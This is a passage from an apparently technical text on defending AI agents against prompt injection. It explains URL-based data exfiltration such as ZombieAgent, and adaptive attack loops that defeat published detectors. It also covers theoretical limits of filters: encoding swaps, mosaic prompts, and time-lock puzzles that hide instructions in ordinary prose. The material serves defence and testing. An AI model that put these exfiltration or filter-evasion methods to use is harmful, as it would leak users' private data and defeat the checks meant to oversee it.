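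ZombieAgent, an attack from the security firm Radware, used this method against ChatGPT. After ShadowLeak, OpenAI had restricted the addresses ChatGPT could open, but the restriction still allowed a single character at the end. The injection supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, with a special token for spaces, and ChatGPT sent the data one character at a time by opening the matching addresses. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from opening links found in emails unless they appeared in a public index or met another condition. This made the method harder, but Rehberger points out that anyone with a reasonably large blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough for every letter and digit.

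If the agent makes $k$ requests and can choose among $N$ permitted addresses each time, its choices carry up to

$$C = k \log_2 N$$

bits. Sixteen requests among 36 addresses carry $16 \times 5.17 = 82.7$ bits, which is exactly enough for a 16-character code of lower-case letters and digits.

Rehberger suggests keeping the agent from requesting the same address twice in a session, either by refusing the repeat request or by reusing a stored copy of the page. He also notes that requests can arrive out of order, which makes the message harder to read. The table shows how much these obstacles reduce the amount of data that requests can carry out.

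| What the attacker can see | Number of possible messages | Capacity for $N = 36$, $k = 16$ |
|---|---|---|
| Order, with repeats allowed | $N^k$ | 82.7 bits |
| Order, without repeats | $N!/(N-k)!$ | 77.0 bits |
| Only which addresses the agent opened, without repeats | $\binom{N}{k}$ | 32.8 bits |

Forbidding repeats does little if the attacker can see the order. If the order is also lost, the attacker gets only 32.8 bits of the 16-character code, less than half, and would need around $10^{15}$ attempts to guess the rest. But 32.8 bits are enough to encode any nine-digit number, including many bank account numbers.

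The attacker can also publish more pages, one for each character in each position, so that one page would mean "the third character is k". This takes $16 \times 36 = 576$ pages. The agent never has to open a page twice and the order doesn't matter, so the attacker gets the entire code. With 4,096 pages, each request carries 12 bits, so seven requests would be enough. Rehberger mentions vocabularies of thousands of addresses, but he also thinks the attacker would have to teach the model the mapping through the injection, and a model may make mistakes with a long mapping.

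A limit on the number of requests per session is therefore more useful against bulk theft than against short secrets. Sending a 2,000-character email takes 2,000 requests at one page per character, and about 870 with the collection of 4,096 pages. A limit of twenty requests would stop both. It would not protect a password or the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company has accepted a takeover offer. The agent can send that answer in a single request by opening one page for yes or another for no.

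The attacker doesn't necessarily need to own the site. A public view counter on a trusted platform also reveals that someone opened a page, so a developer who checks only whether a site is trustworthy will miss this leak.

### Lockdown Mode

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT setting that removes most outgoing requests instead of judging them. OpenAI describes it in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) as an option for people at high risk, such as executives and security teams. Since June it has also been available for personal accounts. With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The agent can still choose among 36 pages, but the attacker's server receives nothing when it opens one, so the capacity for sending data out through browsing is zero.

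Restricting network access removes much of what makes an agent useful. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, with the mode on, search results can be out of date or missing, and ChatGPT may not show images in its answers. Deep Research and agent mode are off, generated code in the Canvas editor can't access the network, and ChatGPT can't download files to analyse them. Personal accounts also lose the shopping and personal finance features, as well as live connections to outside services where these conflict with the protections. Users can still upload files and generate images, and they can switch the mode off for a single chat. Switching it off is reasonable for a task that needs the live web if the chat contains nothing private, but doing so halfway through a conversation about a contract restores the risk of a leak.

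Willison approves of the design because it removes one part of the lethal trifecta without relying on a model's judgment. In his note on *OpenAI Help* (2026), he adds that the mode's existence implies ChatGPT's normal settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker. OpenAI's announcement supports him, as it says some network features carry risks that the industry's defences don't yet fully address.

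Data can still leak in Lockdown Mode. The mode has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In company accounts, administrators decide which connected apps stay available, and an app that can write may expose data to an attacker without any web request. For example, if the assistant can comment on a ticket that an outside customer can read, an attacker posing as a customer could read the data there. OpenAI advises against allowing write actions unless the administrator is sure that no attacker can see the result. It also says that the mode doesn't stop injections from affecting answers and doesn't guarantee that no data will leak.

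Ticket comments, DNS lookups and page views are all observable events, and the same condition applies to each of them. Let $O(d)$ be everything an attacker can observe when the private data is $d$, including the order and timing of requests. The channel is closed if

$$O(d) = O(d') \quad \text{for all possible } d \text{ and } d'.$$

The channel is closed only if changing the private data changes nothing the attacker can see. Checking addresses usually slows the leak without stopping it, because the model still has some choice over the request. Once the model has read private data, it must have no influence on any request an attacker can observe.

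The mail assistant can still load images if the program fetches every image in an incoming email when the message arrives, before any model reads it, and keeps the copies. The sender learns that the message arrived, but the requests don't depend on what the user's archive contains. The program can also block all remote images in the model's answers, strip links from the documents it creates, and deny its code sandbox both web access and DNS.

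Links in the summary are more difficult, because users want to click them. The model can refer to a link by number and let ordinary code insert the address from the original email. The attacker then can't make the model write the contract price into an address. But if the email has 36 links, the model can still choose which one to show, and a click would reveal up to 5.17 bits to the sender.

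## How filters fare against attackers who adapt

Most scores that developers publish for their filters come from static attack sets. A filter can do well on these and still fail an adaptive test, in which the attacker studies the defence, observes the result of each attempt, and rewrites the text until it works or the budget runs out.

### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps:

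1. Propose: a person or a model writes several candidate texts.
2. Score: the attacker tries each candidate on the target and rates how close it came.
3. Select: the attacker keeps the most promising ones.
4. Update: the attacker uses the results to decide how to write the next batch.

Suppose an attacker wants the mail assistant to forward a contract. A blunt command gets a detector score of 0.99, and a version phrased as a note from the legal department gets 0.70. Both fail, but an attacker who sees the scores knows to refine the second. Without the scores, the attacker couldn't tell which version came closer to passing.

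Adaptive tests differ in what the attacker may know. The most generous tests give the attacker the target model's weights, which makes it possible to calculate how each change to the text affects the output. Others show the attacker the probabilities behind the output, and the strictest show only the output itself. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the system works, a principle of cryptography that dates from 1883. They also let the attacker use a lot of computing power, arguing that a defence isn't fundamentally secure if it can be broken in a day with a cluster of graphics processors.

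### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences in work they reported in October 2025 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Defences that only reword the prompt fared badly against adaptive attacks. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, or marking the text off with delimiters, held the success rate of fixed attacks to as little as 1%, but the adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

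A program built around Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked the four detectors. It wrote eight candidate attacks at a time, and a second model rated each result from 1 to 10. The program could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, but its attacks usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The query counts below are medians for successful searches only.

| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Queries needed | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Queries needed |
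|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |

Without any detector, GPT-5 Mini had resisted every fixed attack, but the search broke it in three-quarters of the scenarios. Prompt Guard did not change that figure. Protect AI's 81% is not directly comparable because Nasr and colleagues left out some scenarios for that detector. PIGuard helped protect both models, but they completed far fewer tasks with it.

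The search also defeated MELON, which runs the agent a second time without the user's request. Against an agent using Llama 3.3 70B, it succeeded 76% of the time without any information that MELON was in use, and 95% of the time when given the details of the method.

Nasr and colleagues attacked the DataSentinel detector using reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model on its own successes. They tried to make an application built to judge a text's mood classify spam instead, or the reverse. The attacking model did badly at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them. It got past the detector in every case, and the hijacked application did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended one. The successful text presented the new task as a way to do the original one, so it didn't conflict with the detector's instruction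 to repeat a secret key.

As a group, people did even better than the search program. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, where they could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls. In 29 scenarios that both people and the program attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. This compares the combined attempts of many people with a single run of the program. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

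Most individual submissions failed, though. In the MELON challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions worked without the defence and 0.4% with it, but enough people tried that someone still got past it.

### An attacker who can't see the score

In the automated detector tests, the attacker received the detector's confidence score and verdict after every try. A stranger who emails the mail assistant gets neither. But three of the four detectors are open models, which anyone can download and query without limit. Hiding the score therefore protects an application only if the attacker can't obtain the detector or doesn't know which one the application uses. Even with a copy of the detector, an attacker still can't reproduce the application's exact prompt, tools and threshold.

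*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker with much less information. The attacker doesn't know which defence is in place or what the user will ask. It plants one text that many users' agents will read and learns only how often the text worked, as a fraudster could by counting the payments that arrive. Over six rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro uses a ranked list of earlier attempts to guess what kind of defence it faces and write a new text.

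Ma and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on ten defences and five models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. With GPT-4o mini, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded. Against Protect AI's defence on the same model, the success rate rose from 7.2% for fixed attacks to 15.4% for adaptive ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard rose only from zero to 4.6%.

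These rates are far below those in the earlier study, perhaps partly because the attacker couldn't see scores. But the attacker also had a tiny budget, and the target models were different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding scores. PIGuard also helped keep the rates low, since the same attacker succeeded in 52.4% of cases against GPT-4o mini with no defence.

The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. With GPT-4o mini, attacks got past PIGuard and worked 17.3% of the time when the request specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as the items on a to-do list. In the second case, an injection can be written as another item on the list and doesn't need to sound like a command. For the mail assistant, "Deal with whatever is in my inbox" is a riskier request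 than "Tell Maria I'll be late".

### A detector trained on real attacks

Those detectors date from 2024 and 2025, so a newer one might do better. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections that a browser agent had encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They trained a small detector on pairs of pages that were identical except for the injection, so that it couldn't learn to rely on a page's topic or layout. It recognised injections better than every general-purpose model they tested, including GPT-6 Astra.

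They then placed it in front of an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and attacked 1,024 tasks up to 64 times each. After each failure, one model analysed what had gone wrong and another rewrote the text.

| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds on the first try, with the original text | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack succeeds within 8 tries | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attack succeeds within 64 tries | 93.55% | 84.18% |
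| Agent completes harmless tasks | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections, which would be an excellent result in a static test. Against the adaptive attacker, it mainly slowed the attacks, raising the average number of tries from about 10 to 17. Users might not notice a successful attack. With the detector on, 194 attacks made the agent change something, such as a file or a message, and in 182 of them the agent also finished the user's task.

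Chen and colleagues attacked six other agents without the detector. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 5, on 30.66% of tasks, followed by GPT-5.5 at 65.23%. Against the other four, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2, they succeeded on 79 to 95% of tasks. Attacks meant to make Sonnet 5 change something succeeded at a rate of 7.90%, compared with 40.57% for those meant to make it give a wrong answer.

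### More rounds and more attackers

Two further studies tested attacks directly on models, without a detector. They are relevant here because an attack that passes a filter must still work on the model.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the ICML conference, set Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against one another in 21 scenarios. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and kept a memory of all of them, while the defending model started each round with none. In the first round, attacks succeeded in 0% of contests against both Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, the success rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and they were still rising when the contests ended.

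The improvement came from learning as well as from the number of tries. In a separate test on three scenarios, an attacker with 15 tries and access to its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while one with 15 tries but no memory of them won none.

In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single attacker with 16 agents in eight teams (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*). Each team started with a different strategy, and the agents shared notes and lists of the best attempts. Each agent could test 20 texts, for 320 in all. An attack succeeded if it made the target call one particular tool unrelated to the user's request. This table gives the results for 100 scenarios with Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker they tried.

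| Target model | Scenarios broken within 150 tries | Within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon is much harder to break than its predecessors, but it is also a better attacker. When three older Gemini models attacked it with the same method, none broke any scenario within 150 tries, so a developer who tested only with those models would have recorded a perfect score.

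These numbers probably overstate the danger to a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's external defences, gave the attackers partial credit for near misses, and chose harmless goals, which a model has less reason to refuse. In one smaller test, they left the defences on and had GLM-5.3 lead the attack on Gemini 3.6 Flash. GLM-5.3 broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries, and a published attack program broke 2. That is a low rate, but 25 is also a small number of tries.

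### What a 1% chance becomes

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$P_n = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 1\%$ and $n = 100$, this gives $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. The attacker passes 50% after 69 tries.

Such small chances of success are typical. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, and a 90% chance in 26 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

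Real tries aren't independent, as Chen and colleagues' results with the detector show. The original texts succeeded 1.37% of the time. If every later try had the same chance, the attacker would have succeeded on 10% of tasks after 8 tries and 59% after 64. It actually succeeded on 60% and 84%, because it learned from its failures. But starting from 60% at 8 tries, the formula predicts 99.9% at 64. The attacker fell short of that because it had succeeded on the easier tasks early, leaving the hard ones. The formula therefore tends to underestimate an attacker who learns and overestimate how quickly the attacker will succeed on the last few tasks.

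Resending the same email doesn't give an attacker another chance to pass a detector that gives the same text the same score each time. It may give them another chance to fool the model, since most models choose their words partly at random. If the attacker sends the email to 100 companies that use the same detector, either all 100 copies will pass or all will be blocked, so the attacker needs only one wording that passes.

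### Two filters in a row

Developers often add a second detector to catch what the first one misses. Let $m_1$ be the share of attacks that the first detector misses, and $m_{2|1}$ the share of those that the second misses as well. The share that gets past both is

$$m_{12} = m_1 \cdot m_{2|1}.$$

Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ if their errors are independent. If both miss the same attacks, the second detector's miss rate on attacks that get past the first, $m_{2|1}$, is 100%, and the pair still misses 10%. Two detectors trained on similar examples will likely miss between 1% and 10%. False alarms also accumulate, so if each detector flags 1% of harmless mail, the pair flags up to 2%.

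Even if the two detectors are fully independent, adding the second only delays an attacker. An attacker who picks wordings at random needs 22 tries for a 90% chance of getting past one such detector and 230 for the pair. An attacker who can tell which detector blocked a message may need far fewer, because they can find a way past each detector separately and then combine the two. An application should therefore never disclose which check blocked a message.

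*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether detectors stop the attacks that would have worked. About 40% of a set of injections succeeded against two small undefended models. The attacks missed by two detectors in production use succeeded 39 to 44% of the time, about as often as the attacks they caught would have (37 to 46%). The detectors let through between 53% and 68% of the attacks that worked on the undefended models.

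*Confidently Wrong* treats this as a failing, since a good detector would catch dangerous attacks more often than ones that would fail anyway. But independent errors would produce the same pattern, so for these attacks a developer could reasonably multiply the two rates. With both layers in place, roughly a quarter of the attacks would have worked, compared with two-fifths without the detector.

An adaptive attacker undoes this independence by keeping only texts that pass every layer. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that detectors that work in different ways are still harder to evade together than one improved detector, because the attacker has to satisfy several unrelated conditions at once. This is plausible, but Nasr and colleagues report that combining detectors did not stop their attacks. A second detector helps most against attackers who aren't adapting to either one.

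### What defenders have in their favour

Adaptive tests give the attacker advantages that a stranger sending email may not have. Defenders can limit how often an attacker tries, what they learn from each attempt, and how long they keep their account, though the evidence for these measures is uneven.

Rate limits work only if they are very strict. The median successful search against a detector on Gemini 2.5 Pro took between 21 and 46 queries, so a limit of ten would have stopped at least half of those searches, while a limit of 1,000 a day would have stopped none. Chen and colleagues' attacker needed only eight tries for 60% of its tasks. A company can't reasonably limit each sender to a handful of emails, and senders can easily get new addresses. Limits make more sense for new accounts with the assistant, where an attacker is likely to practise.

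Account bans have better support. Davies and colleagues beat Anthropic's classifiers with an automated search, but found that the search set off a relatively large number of flags while developing an attack. The UK AI Security Institute therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests, since checking each request separately can't detect such a search. If a new account with the mail assistant receives fifty flagged emails in an hour, each slightly different, its owner is probably practising an attack. The provider can suspend the account before the attacker finds a wording that works. But the provider gets no flags from an attacker who practises on a downloaded detector and a rented model.

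In an indirect attack, the attacker often gets only one chance, because a suspicious email may alert the victim. How much this helps the defender depends on how well the attacker can rehearse. Jain and colleagues recorded the texts from 62 successful contests and replayed them unchanged. The texts worked again in 67.2% of trials against the same model, but in only 11.8% against the other two models. Each replay used the full series of attempts, so a single email would probably do worse. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen, and none of them worked on any closed model.

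However, attackers who get only one attempt can still succeed if they rehearse on a good copy of the target. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find injections. It practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. The memory attacks that Zhang and colleagues prepared on a copy of a typical agent also worked with a single email and no feedback. Anyone can subscribe to a popular mail assistant and rehearse on the product itself, so limiting attackers to one attempt protects custom-built assistants better than popular ones.

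Filters are most clearly worth having against unskilled attackers. When Chen and colleagues replayed injections from real websites, the injections succeeded on only 0.49 to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. Their detector cut the highest rate to 1.37%. Nasr and colleagues also accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Filters and training also slow down skilled attackers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the time his team at the UK AI Security Institute needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, though they still broke every system they tested. An attacker may not think one person's holiday photos are worth seven hours of expert work, but may well spend that long to steal a takeover plan or an $88,000 payment.

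Defenders can also run the attack loop themselves, as OpenAI did when it used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a later exercise with scenarios from the public contest, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6, and none of the contest's human-written attacks worked. A different attacker might do better, since GPT-5.6 was trained against this one. On the other hand, the exercise left out the filters and other safeguards in OpenAI's products.

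### How to test a filter

A developer should test the whole assistant, with the filter set to the threshold it will use in practice. An attack succeeds if the contract leaves the mailbox, whatever score the detector gave the email. The developer should run the same attacks with and without the filter, or they may credit the filter with the model's own resistance. For example, only 0.3% of AutoDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 without any defence, so any filter in front of it would have looked nearly perfect. The developer also needs to measure how many ordinary tasks the assistant still completes.

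Testers should know how the filter works and see its scores, even if real attackers won't. This shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy, as the rise from 76% to 95% did for MELON. A second test with realistic access gives a better estimate of the actual risk. In both tests, they should plot attack success after 1, 10 and 100 tries, since a single percentage means little without the number of tries.

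Varying the wording of test attacks isn't enough, because an attacker can also change the goal. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares injections whose goal is unrelated to the user's task with injections meant to produce a nearly correct answer, such as an announcement with the wrong meeting time. With three tries per task, the unrelated injections succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 70B in 3.2% of cases, and those meant to produce a nearly correct answer succeeded in 36.7%. A test of the mail assistant should therefore include attacks that falsify account numbers or alter dates, as well as attacks that steal contracts.

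Someone should also check the scoring by reading a sample of both the attacks marked as successes and those marked as failures. Nasr and colleagues' attacking model learned to earn high scores against one defence by repeating the target phrase many times, which proved nothing about the defence. Scoring can also miss real successes. In Deep and colleagues' test of an output filter, an encoded leak would have counted as a failed attack.

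If automated attacks find nothing, the developer should still pay skilled people to try. If those people fail on all of 80 independently chosen tasks, their true success rate could still be as high as 3.7% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and that limit applies only to attackers with the same skill and budget. Old attacks are worth keeping to check that an update hasn't reopened a known vulnerability, but the developer needs to repeat the adaptive test whenever a stronger attacking model comes out.

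## What theory says filters cannot do

An adaptive test can show that a particular filter fails, but not whether a better one would work. Several groups of mathematicians and cryptographers have therefore asked whether any filter could be right every time. The answer depends largely on whether the filter's rule concerns a text's form or its meaning.

### Form and meaning

A program can scan any reply and correctly determine whether it contains the string 482000 or a phrase from a banned list, because these are questions about the text's form. Whether a reply would harm the user is a question about meaning, and the answer can depend on what the words refer to, what any code in the reply would do, and who reads it.

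A rule is decidable if some program always finishes and always gives the right verdict on whether a text breaks it. A perfect filter blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce every finite string, a perfect filter exists exactly when the rule is decidable. If the rule is undecidable, every filter gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs, even if the filter is itself a language model.

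Rules about meaning are often undecidable, unlike most rules about form. Real models have a maximum output length, however, so only finitely many outputs are forbidden, and a perfect filter could in principle list them all. But there are roughly $10^{395}$ different texts of 200 printable characters, so nobody could write the list.

### Judging what a program will do

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to language models in three steps. They began with Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no program can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

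No filter for a coding agent can block every program that would ever delete the user's mailbox and allow all the others. For any given calculation, someone could write a program that runs the calculation and then deletes the mailbox. That program is harmful if and only if the calculation finishes. A perfect filter could therefore tell whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that.

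Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a short program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November. A filter that could certify this program as safe would have settled the conjecture.

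Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. An application can also stop a program after a set time, so a filter can run the program in isolation until then and check what it does. According to Pérez-Acle, a filter that must always be right can't be much faster than this. For any faster filter, someone can write a program that runs the filter on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrives before the time limit is wrong.

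Most emails aren't programs, so this result matters mainly for coding agents and assistants that run code. Amer and colleagues extend it to messages, but only for an idealised recipient that carries out any program in a message exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They point out that reading documents doesn't by itself make an agent such a recipient, and that the result is not a theorem about persuasion.

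### A swap that defeats any filter on meaning

The second step in Glukhov and colleagues' argument also covers outputs of limited length. It concerns filters that read only the model's output, and it starts from a reasonable requirement: if a filter forbids a message because of its meaning, it must also forbid an encoded copy that the recipient can decode. Encrypting a stolen contract doesn't make it safe to send to someone who has the key. If $P$ is the set of permitted outputs and $g$ is a reversible encoding, the requirement is

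$$x \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \notin P \quad \text{whenever the recipient knows } g^{-1}.$$

The argument also relies on the assumptions that the model can apply any encoding a user describes and that the filter has no information about which encodings the recipient can undo.

Suppose the mail assistant can send only three messages: "Lunch at noon", "See you Monday" and "The bid is $482,000". The filter forbids the third. An attacker gets the model to swap the first and third messages, so that "Lunch at noon" means the bid is $482,000. A filter based on meaning then has to block "Lunch at noon" for any recipient who might know about the swap. The attacker could also swap "See you Monday" with the bid, so the filter has to block all three messages. The only other consistent policy is to allow all three, including the bid.

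The same argument works for any number of messages. If a filter permits one message and forbids another, some encoding swaps the two, so a filter that judges meaning consistently must permit all messages or none.

This depends heavily on the word "might". Almost nobody who receives "Lunch at noon" has agreed on a code, and the proof only rules out certainty, so a filter that accepts a small risk can let the message through. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the strict result doesn't cover filters that judge prompts and outputs together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Such a filter might detect the request to swap messages.

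A user could make filtering harder with a standard key-exchange method, which lets two parties agree on a secret key in public. A filter could then read the whole conversation and still be unable to decrypt the answer. The model would have to carry out the method correctly, which is much easier if it can run code.

### A forbidden whole from permitted parts

The third step applies even to filters that check only form. A user can ask for several harmless things in separate conversations and combine them into something the filter would have blocked, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. One of their examples is a program that secretly records what someone types. Its parts include an email asking the reader to download a file and a function that sends a file to a server. Both have ordinary uses, and a filter that sees one conversation at a time can't tell what the user will do with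 them.

An attacker who gets automatic replies from the mail assistant could ask whether a bid is above $250,000, then whether it is above $375,000, and so on. Each yes or no reveals little, but 19 of them are enough to find any whole-dollar amount up to $500,000.

An attacker can extract a secret even through a filter that permits only two outputs. The attacker lets one output stand for 0 and the other for 1, then asks the model for the secret one bit at a time. A 16-character code stored with eight bits per character takes 128 answers. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that an output filter can prevent this completely only if it permits a single output.

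The attack has practical limits. The attacker needs many answers. In the extreme case, the model must also follow instructions about bits without making mistakes. The attacker also has to know how to put the parts together. A model that will output any letter of the alphabet hasn't revealed a secret to someone who doesn't know which letters to ask for. A provider can look for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations, though an attacker may use several accounts.

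### Time-lock puzzles

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can hide encrypted instructions in ordinary prose. The model in the proof can read these instructions, but a much faster filter can't. Refusing text that looks like gibberish, as encrypted text usually does, is therefore not enough to block them.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send a message "to the future". Anyone can solve the puzzle, but only after a certain amount of computation. The sender picks two large primes $p$ and $q$, multiplies them to get $n$, and picks a random number $r$. The solution is

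$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

the remainder after dividing $r^{2^t}$ by $n$. The solver, who knows only $n$, $r$ and $t$, starts with $r$ and squares it $t$ times, keeping only the remainder each time. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so adding more processors hardly helps.

The sender has a shortcut. Knowing the primes, the sender can first reduce the exponent to

$$e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1)$$

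and then calculate $r^e \bmod n$. For example, let $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, so that $n = 77$. The exponent is $1024 \bmod 60 = 4$, and the solution is $2^4 = 16$. A solver without the primes needs ten squarings to reach the same answer. In a real puzzle the primes are too large to find by factoring $n$, and $t$ can be in the billions. Nobody has proved that there is no faster method without the primes, but cryptographers have not found one in three decades.

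### Instructions that a faster filter can't find

Ball and colleagues hide the puzzle in the random choices that a language model makes when it writes. If a model is equally likely to begin an email with "Hi" or "Hello", for instance, the choice can carry one bit. The attack in the proof has four steps:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful instruction. Before anyone solves the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random bits.
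2. The attacker has a language model write an innocent prompt, using these bits in place of the random numbers that normally determine its choice of words.
3. The target model knows how the prompt-writing model works, so it can recover the bits from the words.
4. The target model solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

The prompt's words follow almost the same probabilities as those in any other prompt the writing model might have produced, so a detector will find nothing unusual unless it solves the puzzle.

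Theorem 1 states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is an attacker who runs about as fast as that source and a target model that obeys the attacker's hidden instructions. No filter much faster than that model can tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. It also requires the filter to let innocent prompts through, since a filter that blocks everything would catch every attack.

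Formally, "much faster" means that the filter's running time grows more slowly than $t^{\epsilon}$, where $t$ is the number of steps the puzzle takes and $\epsilon$ is some unspecified number between 0 and 1. If $\epsilon$ were one half and the puzzle took a million steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to roughly a thousand steps. The theorem doesn't settle what a filter could do with half the model's computation.

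Two further theorems cover any filter that runs in a feasible time, including one slower than the model. They show that an attacker can hide instructions from such a filter if the attacker and the model share a secret key, or if the model has a public key that the attacker can use. An ordinary model has no such key, but someone who publishes a model could build one in as a back door.

### Harm that no efficient filter can detect

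An output filter checks both the prompt and the answer, so it has more information than a prompt filter. Ball and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that this isn't always enough. For every model that gives sufficiently varied answers, there is a second model of similar speed whose answers are harmful by some standard. No efficient filter can tell the second model's answers from the first's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

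In a similar construction, the second model hides a puzzle in its own answer. It can do this quickly because it picks the primes, but the puzzle is too hard for any feasible filter to solve. Ball and colleagues call their standard of harm a harmfulness oracle, which solves the puzzle and judges the hidden content. The oracle represents what the answer would cause in the world. Neither the model nor the filter can consult it, and nobody has to be able to compute it.

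This makes Theorem 4 less alarming than it sounds. A recipient without the primes couldn't read the hidden content either, so the answer is harmful only because the oracle classifies it as harmful. Ball and colleagues note that an easier puzzle would also work, but the result would hold only against filters that run for much less time than solving the puzzle takes.

The paper also gives a more realistic example, a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of clients to cut costs. A reviewer might miss this, but the theorem doesn't prove that real business plans are as hard to judge as time-lock puzzles.

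### The same answer for an attacker and a defender

Judging harm can be hard even without any hidden content. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 5.5 that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy and asked for strategies. The model refused. When they claimed to fear that a coworker would do this to them, it listed the tactics to watch for, which an attacker could also use.

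Mattsson and colleagues model the problem as a zero-sum game in which an AI advises a defender but can't keep its advice from an attacker. They prove that, in a broad class of such games, advice that always lets the defender find its best strategy also lets an attacker with at least as much computing ability find its own.

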